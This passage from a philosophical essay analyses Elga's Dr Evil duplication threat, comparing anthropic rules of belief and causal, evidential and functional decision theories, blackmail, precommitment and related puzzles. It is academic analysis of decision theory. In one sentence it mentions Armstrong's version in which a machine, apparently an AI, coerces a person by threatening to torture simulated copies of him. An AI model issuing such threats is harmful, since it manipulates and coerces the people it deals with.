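It is no longer true that more than half suffer whatever happens, because in one case nobody does. Under self-indication, each row's weight is proportional to its chance times its number of people. The expected number of victims is 196/216 and the expected number of people is 1,176/216, so the probability of torture is exactly 1/6, which matches the die. Under self-sampling, each row's weight is its chance alone, and the probability is about 33%. With a limit of ten rolls, self-indication still gives 1/6, while self-sampling gives 54%.

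As the limit rises, a run without a 6 becomes less likely but would involve more people. Under self-indication, this outcome keeps about two-thirds of the total weight, and its survivors bring the probability of torture down to 1/6. In the unlimited game, it has probability zero, and the headcount omits it. The calculation from the die considers one roll at a time, so it doesn't depend on this outcome.

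Weatherson finds the error in the last step of the headcount, where Odysseus infers that the probability of torture is above 1/2 overall because it is above 1/2 for every possible total. This inference works when there are finitely many possible totals, but with infinitely many it can fail for someone who accepts equal credence, just as Morgan's reasoning about her two numbers did.

A limit on the number of copies removes the conflict, and any real PDF has limited resources. But a Dr Evil who uses self-indication can be left without a definite credence in being a copy even if he is sure that the number is finite. Suppose his credence is 1/2 that the PDF made one copy, 1/4 that it made two, 1/8 that it made four, and so on. Each possibility adds 1/2 to the expected number of copies, which is therefore infinite, and Armstrong notes that self-indication fails in such cases. Here *q* falls exactly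 as fast as 1/*n*, which is enough to stop a single bluff from working better by naming a bigger number. To have a definite credence in being a copy, Dr Evil must either have credences that fall faster than that as *n* grows or believe that there is an upper limit on how many copies the PDF could have made.

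## What if copies are made only when the target refuses?

In the versions discussed so far, the PDF has either made its copies or not by the time Dr Evil reads the letter, so his choice can't affect whether they exist. Suppose instead the letter says that the PDF has made no copies and will make none if he surrenders. If he refuses, it will make *n* copies with his memories up to just before he chose. Each will wake in a replica of the battlestation, apparently yet to choose, and the PDF will torture those who refuse. Stuart Armstrong published a version of this threat in 2010 in which the threatener is a machine.

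Dr Evil can't be sure that no copies exist yet, because every copy will remember reading the same letter, so he may already be one.

The calculations below use *g* = 100, *t* = 1,000 and *n* = 1,000. Giving in is worth zero to everyone, and the copies choose as the original did. (The PDF also needs a lab somewhere other than the Earth, since it has to carry out the threat after Dr Evil has refused to give up his bomb.)

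### What the choice reveals

If Dr Evil follows evidential decision theory, he asks what he would learn from each choice. If he gives in, then the original gave in, there are no copies, and he is the original. That is worth zero. If he refuses, then the original refused, and he is one of 1,001 people who face this choice. He is 99.9% likely to be a copy, so refusing is worth

(100 − 1,000 × 1,000) / 1,001,

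or about −999. If he wants the Earth destroyed whoever he is, refusing is worth about −899. He gives in either way.

Dr Evil doesn't have to decide between self-sampling and self-indication first. They differ on how to weigh histories with different numbers of people, but once he supposes he will make a particular choice, only one history is left.

Dr Evil can also have reason to give in when his copies' choices match his only very loosely. Copies are made only if the original refuses, so whether he is the original or a copy, his refusing proves that the original refused, even if copies often choose differently. If each copy has a probability *s* of refusing, he should give in when *nst* is greater than *g*. With these numbers, that means any *s* above 1 in 10,000.

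The conditional threat is therefore as effective against an evidential reasoner as a thousand copies already in the lab would be. If he surrenders, the PDF never has to make any copies.

David Lewis complained that evidential decision theory recommends "managing the news", like an ostrich that hides from bad news. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the complaint but think Lewis's own example, Newcomb's problem, doesn't prove it. Functional decision theory gives the same advice as evidential decision theory in that problem, and they say that whatever is wrong with functional decision theory, it doesn't make the ostrich's mistake. They offer a new case to support the complaint.

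Surrendering would save Dr Evil from torture if he were a copy, so it isn't purely a matter of managing the news. But suppose the PDF tortured every copy, whatever the copy did. Surrendering would then protect no existing copy, and would leave the original worse off by 100. An evidential reasoner would still surrender, since this would show that he was the original and had nothing to fear. He can point out that nobody who surrenders is tortured. A causal reasoner would refuse without hesitation, replying that those who surrender were never in danger.

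### Why a selfish causal reasoner can't settle

In the PDF's actual threat, copies can save themselves by giving in, and the causal reasoner's choice is harder because the effects of his act depend on whether he is the original. If he is, he gains 100 by refusing. Refusing also brings a thousand people into existence, but he is selfish and doesn't care about them. If he is a copy, he loses 1,000 by refusing.

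Whichever choice Dr Evil expects to make, the other looks better. If he expects to give in, he must be the original, since copies exist only if the original refuses. He would then do better to refuse. But if he expects to refuse, he is almost certainly a copy and would do better to give in.

Let *q* now be the credence that a well-informed outsider, such as the PDF's clerk, should have that the original refuses. Since copies exist only if he does, this *q* has the same role as in the case of the bluff, and the same formulas apply. Dr Evil's credence in being a copy is *qn*/(*n* + 1) under self-sampling and *qn*/(1 + *qn*) under self-indication. The value of refusing, compared with giving in, changes with *q* as follows:

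| Credence that the original refuses (*q*) | Value under self-sampling | Value under self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 | +100 |
| 0.01% | +99.9 | 0 |
| 1% | +89 | −900 |
| 9.1% | 0 | −988 |
| 50% | −449 | −998 |
| 100% | −999 | −999 |

Refusing and giving in are equally good when Dr Evil's credence in being a copy is *g*/(*g* + *t*), which is 1/11. Refusing then gives him a 10/11 chance of gaining 100 and a 1/11 chance of losing 1,000, so his expected gain is zero.

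Under self-sampling, *qn*/(*n* + 1) has to equal *g*/(*g* + *t*), so

*q* = *g*(*n* + 1) / ((*g* + *t*)*n*) = 100,100 / 1,100,000,

or about 9.1%. Under self-indication, the odds that he is a copy are *qn* to 1, and they have to equal *g* to *t*. That gives

*q* = *g* / (*nt*) = 100 / 1,000,000,

or 0.01%.

The gap between these figures arises partly because Dr Evil and the clerk can have different credences that the original will refuse. Under self-sampling, both have a credence of 9.1%. Under self-indication, the clerk's is 0.01%, but Dr Evil gives more weight to the history with a thousand extra people, which raises his to 9.1%. So under either assumption, Dr Evil is at the balance point when he thinks there is about a 9% chance that he will refuse.

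Making more copies hardly moves the balance point under self-sampling. With a million copies, it is still about 9.1%, but under self-indication it falls to 0.00001%. With a thousand copies and a milder threat (*t* = 10), the balance point is 91% under self-sampling and 1% under self-indication. If *nt* is less than *g*, there is no balance point, because refusing is better even for someone who is sure that he will refuse.

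A kind causal reasoner doesn't have this problem, because his refusal would now create copies, and he can expect them to refuse as he did and suffer for it. When the copies already existed, his kindness gave him no causal reason to surrender. Now he gives in whether he thinks he is the original or a copy. So Armstrong's point that selfish and altruistic agents decide such puzzles differently applies to causal reasoners here too.

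### Death in Damascus

Decision theorists have studied the same kind of instability in an older puzzle. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there. As the online article *Death in Damascus* explains, once the man sees himself choosing one city, he knows that he would be safe in the other.

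Armendt (2019) observes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that people can change their minds while deliberating even when their only new information is how the deliberation has gone so far. He uses a model from the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which a person leans a little towards whichever act looks better, revises his beliefs to reflect that leaning, and then compares the acts again.

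Dr Evil can deliberate like this too. Suppose he uses self-sampling and starts with a credence of 50% that he will refuse. Refusing then looks much worse than giving in, so he leans towards giving in and his credence drops. Once it falls below 9.1%, refusing looks better, so he leans towards refusing and his credence rises. If he adjusts in small enough steps, his credence settles at 9.1%.

Schwarz's *Dicing with death* describes the corresponding result for the man in Damascus, who can't rationally resolve to stay or to go and whose intentions are stable only when he is exactly undecided. His balance point is 50% because the two cities are equally deadly. Dr Evil's is much lower because a copy has ten times as much to lose by refusing as the original has to gain. The man in Damascus is doomed whatever he does, whereas Dr Evil can make himself safe by giving in, and loses only his plan.

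An agent who ignores what his own decision reveals can lose money. In *Death in Damascus*, suppose someone offers the man a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if he survives. If he thinks he has an even chance of surviving in either city, and doesn't revise that belief as he decides, he buys the ticket. Once he has chosen a city, he realizes that the ticket is worthless and sells it back for a cent.

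The man gains nothing by reconsidering each time he notices what he is about to do, because neither city is a stable choice. Dr Evil would be easy to exploit if he reconsidered in this way. Suppose he had to pay 10 each time he changed his mind. He would be willing to pay up to 100 to switch when he had resolved to give in, and almost 999 when he had resolved to refuse, so he would keep paying until his ten minutes ran out.

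*Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* includes a principle from the philosopher James Joyce that supports stopping at the balance point. Joyce holds that people should act on their assessments only if these take account of all the freely available evidence about what their acts are likely to cause. Dr Evil's inclination to refuse is evidence of this sort, so he should keep revising until he has no more to learn from his inclinations.

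But when he reaches that point, he still has to act. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) discusses a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace that deliberation of this kind ends in a "mixed" decision. For Dr Evil, that would presumably mean refusing with a 9% chance. Plommer argues that in many such cases the proposal relies on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and he tentatively prefers an alternative by Joyce that involves similar deliberation.

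Dr Evil could instead treat the balance point as a tie and choose either act. Both look equally good to him while he is undecided, though he would regret either one as soon as he settled on it.

Dr Evil can't remain undecided. Schwarz imagines that Death's predictions are right only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister is watching and will strike the man down if he ends up unsure what to do. It seems that the man should then pick one of the cities, although he couldn't endorse either choice once he had made it. Schwarz wants decision theory to contain instructions for building an ideal agent, and thinks these should cover cases where there is no stable choice. The PDF's deadline has much the same effect as Death's sister, because if Dr Evil is still undecided when the ten minutes are up, he has failed to surrender.

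Armendt writes in the abstract of *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that instability is fascinating but "not a source of difficulty for causal decision theory." Dr Evil's case partly supports this view. He can consistently be 9% confident that he will refuse, and the theory correctly implies that surrendering and refusing would then be equally good. But this is little help to Dr Evil in deciding whether to surrender, and his decision determines whether a thousand people are created to be tortured.

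### The Evil Genie

Chris Leong's Evil Genie puzzle, posted online in 2018, has almost the same structure as the PDF's conditional threat. A genie gives a selfish person a choice of two wishes, a perfect life or a pelting with eggs, and can predict which one the person will choose. If it predicts the perfect life, it creates many clones who believe they are in the original's position. The wish for a perfect life turns out badly for these clones.

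Someone who wishes for the eggs can infer that the genie made no clones, so he must be the original, and he regrets not asking for the perfect life. Someone who wishes for the perfect life is almost certainly a clone, so he regrets not asking for the eggs.

The eggs correspond to giving in and the perfect life to refusing. The main difference is that the PDF copies the original only after he refuses, while the genie acts on a prediction, so the clones can exist while the original is still deciding. A participant in the online discussion said that the prediction wasn't strictly necessary but made the result more surprising.

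In both puzzles, nearly everyone who has regrets is right to have them. The Dr Evil who surrenders could have had 100 more. If he refuses, the thousand copies who also refuse could have avoided torture. Only the original who refuses is wrong to have regrets, because he expects to be tortured and never is.

If Dr Evil chose the act with the smaller regret, he would give in. He would regret giving in by 100 if he believed he was the original, and regret refusing by 999 if he believed he was probably a copy. An evidential reasoner accepts this comparison, even though the two regrets depend on different beliefs, because each act is evidence for the belief that goes with it. A causal reasoner thinks Dr Evil should judge both acts by the beliefs he has now.

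Leong later wrote *The Unexpected Clanging* to make his own puzzle easier to understand. A toy monkey with a cymbal is hidden in one of two boxes, and you have to estimate the probability that it is in the first. A being called Omega, which has perfectly simulated your deliberation, sets the real probability at half your final estimate. If you settle on zero or make no estimate, Omega puts the monkey in the first box. You therefore know that any estimate is wrong as soon as you settle on it. Leong concludes that some agents could be powerful enough to set traps of this kind, and that their victims can only put up with it.

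The monkey puzzle shows that someone can be in trouble because of what he expects, even if he never acts on it. It is worse than Dr Evil's predicament because no estimate of the monkey's position can be correct, whereas Dr Evil has a consistent set of beliefs at the balance point. But it is also milder because, as a commenter on the post noticed, being slightly wrong may not matter. If you estimate one in a million, the true figure is one in two million, and betting on your estimate would lose you very little. Dr Evil cannot make his error small in this way, because he has to choose between giving up his plan and risking torture.

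### Ten sleepers and two buttons

A participant in the discussion of the Evil Genie argued that the puzzle can arise without clones, predictions or memory loss. Ten selfish people learn the rules of an experiment and go to sleep. The experimenter picks one at random, wakes him and offers him two buttons. If he presses the first, he gets a mild electric shock and everyone goes home. If he presses the second, he gets a candy bar, and the experimenter wakes the other nine in separate rooms and offers them the buttons too. For them, the first button does nothing and the second gives them a shock. The shock is as unpleasant as the candy is pleasant.

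| Who is choosing | First button | Second button |
|---|---|---|
| The sleeper who wakes first | Shock | Candy, and the others wake |
| One of the other nine | Nothing | Shock |

Nobody who wakes knows whether he is the first. If he expects people to press the first button, he must be the first to wake, so he would prefer the candy. If he expects people to press the second, he is probably one of the other nine and would prefer to avoid the shock.

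Someone objected that this works only if the sleepers are similar enough that one person's choice is evidence of another's. Otherwise, pressing the first button doesn't show that you woke first. The participant who proposed the case agreed and compared it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which you do better by defecting if you know that everyone else will cooperate.

The sleepers case also avoids the dispute between self-sampling and self-indication, because all ten sleepers exist whatever happens and each knows he had a one in ten chance of being picked first. Waking up is evidence that somebody else pressed the second button, since each sleeper was certain to wake in that case and otherwise had a one in ten chance. Ordinary updating on this evidence gives the self-indication formula, with *n* = 9. If candy is worth 1 and a shock −1, then *g* is 2 and *t* is 1, and a causal reasoner is at the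 balance point when an outsider would give the first sleeper a 2/9 chance (about 22%) of pressing the second button.

The participant thought the first button was the right choice, as updateless decision theory recommends. If all ten choose alike, a selfish evidential reasoner would press the second button instead. Pressing the first shows him that he woke first and will get a shock, which is worth −1. Pressing the second gives him a one in ten chance of candy and a nine in ten chance of a shock, for an expected value of −0.8. Yet before going to sleep, he would have wanted everyone to press the first button, because he then had only a one in ten chance of a shock.

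This conflict doesn't arise for Dr Evil with the numbers used here, because he loses only his plan by giving in. If the PDF also imposed a penalty of more than 999 on the original for surrendering, an evidential reasoner would refuse, because giving in would be evidence of a worse outcome than refusing.

### Can an option that nobody takes matter?

In the same discussion, an objector worried that because updateless decision theory compares whole plans, it might count people wrongly. If one plan would put a hundred people in your position, the objector thought you might have to count all of them even when comparing other plans.

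In the objector's example, there are a hundred rooms with a person in each, and you see that yours is red. Only the choice made in room 1 has any effect. Under option A, the person in room 1 gets 100 and each of the others loses 10. Under option B, he gets 50 and the others get nothing. If the person in room 1 is going to choose A or B, only his room is red, so you know from seeing red that you are in room 1. If you are selfish, you prefer A.

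Now add option C, which makes everyone lose 1,000. If the person in room 1 is going to choose C, all hundred rooms are red, and the others have had their memories replaced so that they are exact copies of him. Nobody would choose C. But the objector argued that because C is available, anyone who sees red could be any of the hundred people, so he should count them all. Option A then has a total value of 100 − 990 = −890, and he should switch to B. It seems wrong that adding an option everyone rejects should reverse the choice between the other two.

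The defender of updateless decision theory replied that C makes no difference once you have decided whom you care about. If you care equally about all hundred people, however much someone has altered their memories, you should choose B with or without C. If you care only about exact copies of yourself, you should choose A, because the others become exact copies only under C.

The defender's answer seems right. It requires you to accept that someone may count when you evaluate one option but not another, even if he exists in both cases. The two participants agreed that accepting this removes the problem. Dr Evil has to accept something similar, since there is one person in his position if he gives in and 1,001 if he refuses.

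An option that has no chance of being chosen doesn't matter to a causal reasoner, since it adds nothing to his credence that he is a copy. But under self-indication, an option with a very small chance can matter a great deal. Suppose the PDF adds that if Dr Evil sings its anthem, it will make a million copies of him as he was before he sang, and torture any who refuse to surrender. An outsider might put the chance that he sings at one in a million. The expected number of copies is then one, which raises his credence that he is a copy from zero to about one half, even if he is certain not to refuse in any other way. Under self-sampling, it rises only to about one in a million.

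## Should Dr Evil have resolved in advance never to give in?

Before any message arrives, Dr Evil is sure that he is the original. He keeps *g* if he resolves to refuse and loses it if he resolves to surrender, however many copies there are. So the best rule for a selfish man at that moment is never to give in.

Suppose that *g* = 100, *t* = 10 and *n* = 20. In advance, refusing is worth 100 to Dr Evil. Once he has read the letter, his credence that he is the original is 1/21, and refusing is worth (100 − 20 × 10)/21, or about −4.8. He would therefore have given up almost 100 in advance for a device to stop himself surrendering, but after reading the letter he would give up almost 5 to have it switched off.

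### A change of mind he can foresee

People often drop a plan when they learn something new, and usually their earlier selves would have approved. Someone planning a picnic, for example, wants to cancel it if it rains. Dr Evil's earlier self would not have approved of his change of mind. Even if he had known in advance everything he would learn from the letter, and that it would make him doubt who he was, he would still have wanted the man on the moon to refuse.

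The person he means by "me" has changed. Dr Evil and his copies all want "no torture for me", but each means somebody different by it, like Armstrong's two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". Yesterday Dr Evil meant the man on the moon, but the man now reading the letter means himself, and he is probably in the lab.

For this reason, Armstrong makes an exception to one of his principles. He assumes that an agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future copy forgets the commitment or has different preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences even if they are otherwise identical, so the principle doesn't cover them.

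The reversal also depends on how Dr Evil thinks about being copied. If he believes that he survives only where his body does, the men in the lab are strangers to him. But if he thinks that anyone who carries on his memories and character is a continuation of him, he would have a stake in all 21 men before the letter arrived, and would already want them to give in. There is also no reversal for an evidential reasoner who wants the Earth destroyed whichever man he is, since with these stakes he refuses even after reading the letter.

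The copies will remember making any resolve that Dr Evil forms before the copying, feel as committed to it as he does, and suffer if they keep it. He can't arrange for only the original to refuse, because none of them can tell whether he is the original.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Policy-level theories are meant to prevent reversals of this kind. The online article *updateless decision theory* explains that, in Wei Dai's theory of that name, the agent judges a policy, which is a map from observations to actions, by the beliefs she had before making the observations. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes functional decision theory as a generalization of Dai's theory, and mentions related proposals by the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier.

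Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate functional decision theory with a case of blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

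A causal or evidential reasoner who receives the blackmail letter pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so she blackmails such reasoners. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, considers what would happen if her decision procedure told her to pay and what would happen if it told her to refuse. If it told her to pay, the blackmailer would predict that and Fiona would lose $1,000. Fiona refuses because the blackmailer would predict that too, and so would never start the program or send the letter.

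She may refuse even if the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. Fiona sticks to this with the letter in her hand, although she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost her the full million. If the chance of a mistake were above 0.1%, she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an error rate at which she pays, apparently a slip for 0.11%.)

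In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they would prefer to have the agent choose a whole policy instead of a single act, and that as far as they can tell this matters only when several agents are involved. Dr Evil's case does involve several agents, but they all read the same letter and run the same decision procedure, so choosing the act is equivalent to choosing the policy. Either way, he has to consider that if the procedure leads all 21 men to refuse, the original keeps his bomb and the PDF tortures the twenty copies.

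We still have to decide how good or bad that outcome is. This is easy for Fiona, because there is only one of her and her gains and losses are in money. Dr Evil has to decide whose gains and losses to count.

### Whose welfare should the policy serve?

If we count only the original, refusing is worth +100. If we count everyone Dr Evil might be, refusing is worth 100 − 20 × 10 = −100. Both figures come from comparing the same two policies in the same circumstances, so the instruction to choose the best policy doesn't determine which figure to use.

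Dai himself regards this as an open problem. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that "indexical values", which concern what happens to *me*, are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who has them and thinks about them would want to change them. He says updateless decision theory "solves" this only by assuming that the agent has no such values. The theory ranks complete histories of the world, and a selfish man who doesn't know which person in a history he is can't rank them until he decides whose interests to count.

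The figure of −100 also assumes that a copy gains nothing from the original's success. If the copies want the Earth destroyed as much as the original does, all 21 men are better off when everyone refuses, so a functional reasoner refuses.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory starts from the agent's values. An agent who follows it looks for what Armstrong calls a self-confirming linking, a connection between several agents' decisions that comes true if they all believe in it, such as "We will all choose alike." The agent accepts the linking and picks the best joint choice, using the ordinary odds an outsider would use. He never has to work out how likely he is to be a copy.

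Armstrong applies this to Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. At each awakening, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she adds up the winnings from all her awakenings, tails counts double, and she should pay up to two-thirds of a pound. If she averages them, she should pay only up to half a pound. A Beauty who cares nothing for her own welfare and wants the money for a cause also pays up to two-thirds of a pound.

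The selfish Beauty is the hardest to advise, because Armstrong finds two ways of being selfish. A "physically" selfish Beauty cares about one body, so a world where only her double wakes is worth nothing to her. She will pay up to two-thirds of a pound. A "psychologically" selfish Beauty counts whoever wakes as herself, as long as only one person does, and will pay up to half a pound.

These differences affect Dr Evil if his policy can change the number of copies, but not if the copies are certain to exist, because the average over the 21 men then has the same sign as their total.

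### When the resolve is known

Suppose that the PDF would rather not use its vats on someone who won't surrender. If it knows that Dr Evil has resolved to refuse, it makes the copies anyway with a probability of only *f*. The original always gains 100 by refusing, and the expected loss to the copies is now 200*f*, so the total is 100 − 200*f*. This is positive as long as *f* is below one half, so Dr Evil should then refuse even if he counts the gains and losses of everyone he might be.

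| Whose welfare counts | Value of refusing if the copies are certain | Value if the chance is *f* | Refusing is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original's only | +100 | +100 | always |
| Everyone's, added up | −100 | 100 − 200*f* | *f* is below 50% |
| Everyone's, averaged | −4.8 | 100 − 104.8*f* | *f* is below about 95% |

The averaging man is much harder to move because he averages over the people in each history, so the history without copies counts as much as the crowded one. The average is 100 if the PDF makes no copies and −4.8 if it makes twenty. His threshold is the same as that of a causal reasoner who uses self-sampling and thinks the copies exist with probability *f*. The adding man's threshold is the same as that reasoner's would be under self-indication. The choice between two rules of belief has therefore become a choice between adding and averaging over people, and Armstrong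 finds the same correspondence in Sleeping Beauty's case.

The two kinds of selfishness differ in the same way. Suppose a physically selfish man doesn't know which of the 21 possible bodies is his. If his is one of the twenty in the lab, he doesn't exist in a history without copies and gains nothing from it. He has one chance in 21 of enjoying the original's success, so his threshold is 50%. A psychologically selfish man counts the success of a lone Dr Evil as his own, so his threshold is 95%. Armstrong doubts that it makes sense to be unsure in this way whether one exists at all, which is a reason to be wary of the 50% threshold.

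The resolve can have any of these effects only if the PDF knows about it. A secret resolve wouldn't deter the PDF, nor would a public one if the PDF tortured copies for pleasure. The PDF might also find out about the resolve by making a single copy and seeing what he does. One copy would then lose 10, instead of twenty copies losing 200 between them, and refusing would be worth +90 even if everyone counted.

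*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a similar test copy in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor simulates the person choosing. The simulated chooser will presumably cease to exist soon after deciding. Someone who cares only about himself, and not about people who closely resemble him, may therefore think that nothing he does as a simulation will affect his own fate. He should then choose as if he were the real participant. Dr Evil can't reason this way, because the PDF threatens to torture a test copy that refuses to give in. If he is selfish, he has to take seriously the possibility that he is the copy.

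### Does a copy have any reason to keep the resolve?

Fiona can defend her refusal as a gamble with her own money, in which she accepts a small chance of losing a million in return for never having to pay. Dr Evil's resolve puts the original at no risk, because the original gains 100 whether or not the PDF is deterred. If it isn't deterred, the copies suffer for his stubbornness.

This makes the resolve easy to form, and easy to keep for anyone certain that he is the original, since he has no temptation to break it. The copies have the most reason to break it, but they never agreed to it and only remember agreeing.

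Suppose Dr Evil counts everyone and *f* is 0.2, so refusing is worth 100 − 40 = 60. In four histories out of five, the PDF leaves him alone and he gains 100. In the fifth, it makes the copies anyway, and the 21 readers of the letter lose 100 between them by refusing. Fiona can accept a bad outcome in the rare history where a letter arrives because she herself benefits in all the others. A copy exists only in the fifth history, so he wouldn't have been better off if the resolve had worked, because he would never have existed.

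An example in Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) makes this worse for the copy. A man is wondering whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so under the theory he should have children.

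A copy who is glad to be alive could reason in the same way about the PDF. It makes copies of people who give in and tends not to copy those who refuse. If his decision procedure led everyone who uses it to refuse, he would probably never have been made. So if he uses functional decision theory on his own behalf, he has two reasons to surrender: it spares him the torture, and it is the policy that leads the PDF to create him.

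The figure of 100 − 200*f* leaves out this second reason because it rests on the assumption that never existing is neither better nor worse than existing and giving in. Suppose that the life of a copy who surrenders and is treated well is worth 5 more than no life at all. A policy of giving in then creates 20 × 5 = 100 of extra welfare, as much as the original gains by refusing. Refusing creates copies only with a chance of *f*, and each has a life worth 5 − 10 = −5, so refusing is worth 100 − 100*f* in total. Giving in is now better at any *f* above zero. But if even a surrendering copy has a short and frightening life worth −5, preventing that life counts in favour of refusing, which is then better whenever *f* is below two-thirds. Dr Evil therefore can't say whether deterrence is good for the people it prevents from existing until he has a view about whether never being born can be good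 or bad for someone.

The figure of −4.8 already includes the chance, only one in 21, that the man reading the letter is the original and benefits from refusing, so a defender of the resolve can't count that chance as a further reason to refuse. Someone would have a better reason to keep the resolve if he cared about the original's plans for their own sake, or if he judged policies as they looked before anyone had been copied, but a selfish copy does neither.

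### Is a useful disposition a rational one?

Schwarz would object to Fiona's refusal even without any copies. Suppose you can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people but not infallible. You are certain you will never face such a situation again, so refusing wouldn't help you by deterring other blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. You have already received the threat, even if someone who refuses to pay probably wouldn't have, so in his words, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this is only his judgement against that of Yudkowsky and Soares, and that neither side can prove the other wrong from neutral premises.

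They argue that agents like Fiona do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people holding a blackmail letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if one also counts the letters they never receive. He agrees that an engineer designing an agent might reasonably count those, but the engineer is deciding which agent to build, while the person with the letter is deciding what to do.

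The choice of measure matters even more in Dr Evil's case. Refusers always do better when measured by how the original fares over his whole life, but they do worse by 100 when measured by how the 21 readers of the letter fare. The engineer must therefore also specify whether he is working for the original or for the 21 readers.

Schwarz also criticizes what Fiona has to imagine. Her decision procedure is a mathematical function, so when she considers the option she won't take, she supposes that the function has an output it doesn't have. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and says there is no good account of how to reason from one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theorists are no better off, because if the world is deterministic, only one act is possible, and the causal reasoner also has to imagine doing things he can't do.

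Much of Dr Evil's reasoning doesn't require him to suppose anything impossible. He can suppose that all 21 men refuse, and this is enough to get +100 or −100. Only when he counts the benefits of deterrence after the letter has come must he give weight to histories in which the PDF never sent the letter he is reading. Schwarz's objection is strongest here. For a man who counts everyone and knows that the copies exist, no chance *f* remains, and refusing is worse by 100.

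Schwarz also suggests that changing what agents want could make them resist blackmail. If a victim is so proud that he would rather be ruined than submit, refusing is the right choice even by causal decision theory. With Dr Evil's numbers, modest pride is enough. If each man values not having surrendered at 5, the original gains 105 by refusing and each copy loses only 5, so the total is 105 − 100 = +5. The copies inherit the pride just as they would inherit a resolve, but a proud copy refuses because he wants to.

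A more drastic change of values would work however many copies were made. Dr Evil could train himself to care only about the man on the moon, so that his copies would care only about that man too. They would then refuse without inner conflict and accept torture for his sake. Armstrong remarks that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents who can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so, and yesterday's Dr Evil has such a motive.

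A disposition to refuse isn't guaranteed to benefit Dr Evil either. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz imagines a demon who puts a million dollars in a box only for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem, so one-boxers do worse. Yudkowsky and Soares claim their theory is superior only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand, and by that standard the demon is unfair. Schwarz doesn't see why it is any less fair than Newcomb's predictor. A commenter on his post replied that people constantly reward or punish each other for seeming trustworthy, whereas such demons are rare. That is a reasonable defence for everyday life, but Dr Evil has no experience from which to judge whether more organizations go after people who give in to threats against copies or people who are known to refuse.

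### Commitments and latecomers

One proposal from online discussion would let both sides be right by treating functional decision theory as a theory of commitment instead of a theory of rational choice. Nearly everyone agrees that if you can commit in advance not to pay a blackmailer who predicts you well, you should. You might as well make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. From then on you would act much as Fiona does. You would refuse to pay in order to keep your commitment, so you wouldn't have to believe that refusing makes it the case that no letter came.

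Schwarz's account of "binding" is similar, though less warm. A person who binds himself turns his future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. That future self doesn't decide anything, so there is no decision to call rational or irrational. Schwarz reports that Elga, in a 2004 paper with Frank Arntzenius and John Hawthorne, concluded that ideally rational agents need a capacity to bind themselves. Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to the idea.

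On this view, a selfish Dr Evil who saw the threat coming should have bound himself to refuse, because he would have gained 100 and would not have cared about the copies' suffering. A Dr Evil who cared about everyone should have bound himself only if this was likely enough to deter the PDF.

Loyalty to an earlier self is a poor reason for a copy to refuse, however. The copy has existed for only a short time, and a different man made the commitment, for his own benefit and to the copy's disadvantage. This doesn't matter if the copy really is an automaton, because he will refuse anyway. But if he still has a choice, he can ask why he should keep another man's promise. Every reader of the letter can ask the same thing, since he is probably a copy.

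Dr Evil may have made no commitment by the time the letter arrives. Participants in another online discussion considered a similar case, in which a selfish person may be a simulation and has not committed himself in advance. One suggested that he could still adopt updateless decision theory from that moment on, counting only the people in his situation. Another replied that he would then no longer be selfish in the ordinary sense, and might want to think for a long time before changing his values so much.

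The people in Dr Evil's situation are the 21 men reading the letter. If he makes his general commitment now and counts all of them, refusing is worth −100, so he commits to giving in. If he had made it the day before, when he was selfish and certain that he was the original, he would have committed to refusing.

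## Is the threat blackmail, and should a rule against paying blackmailers cover it?

Many people follow a rule of never paying blackmailers, because paying encourages more blackmail. If the PDF's message counts as blackmail, Dr Evil could refuse under that rule and wouldn't need a special commitment about duplicates. But the threat differs from ordinary blackmail in several ways.

| | Ordinary blackmail | The PDF's threat |
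|---|---|---|
| Who suffers for refusing? | The person who refuses | A copy who refuses, but never the original |
| Who can deliver what the threatener wants? | The same person | Only the original |
| Does the threatener gain if the person in danger gives in? | Yes, he gets the money | No, a copy has no bomb to give up |
| Does refusing deter threats? | It can, if blackmailers expect it | It can, if the PDF expects it before making copies, but the original gets the benefit |

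Dup is plainly being threatened, but only Dr Evil can give the PDF what it wants. The scheme works only because the two men have the same evidence and choose alike, so whatever persuades Dup also persuades Dr Evil. If the replica had a window and both men knew it, Dup would see the lab through it and surrender, while Dr Evil would see no window, know he was not the copy, and launch his bomb.

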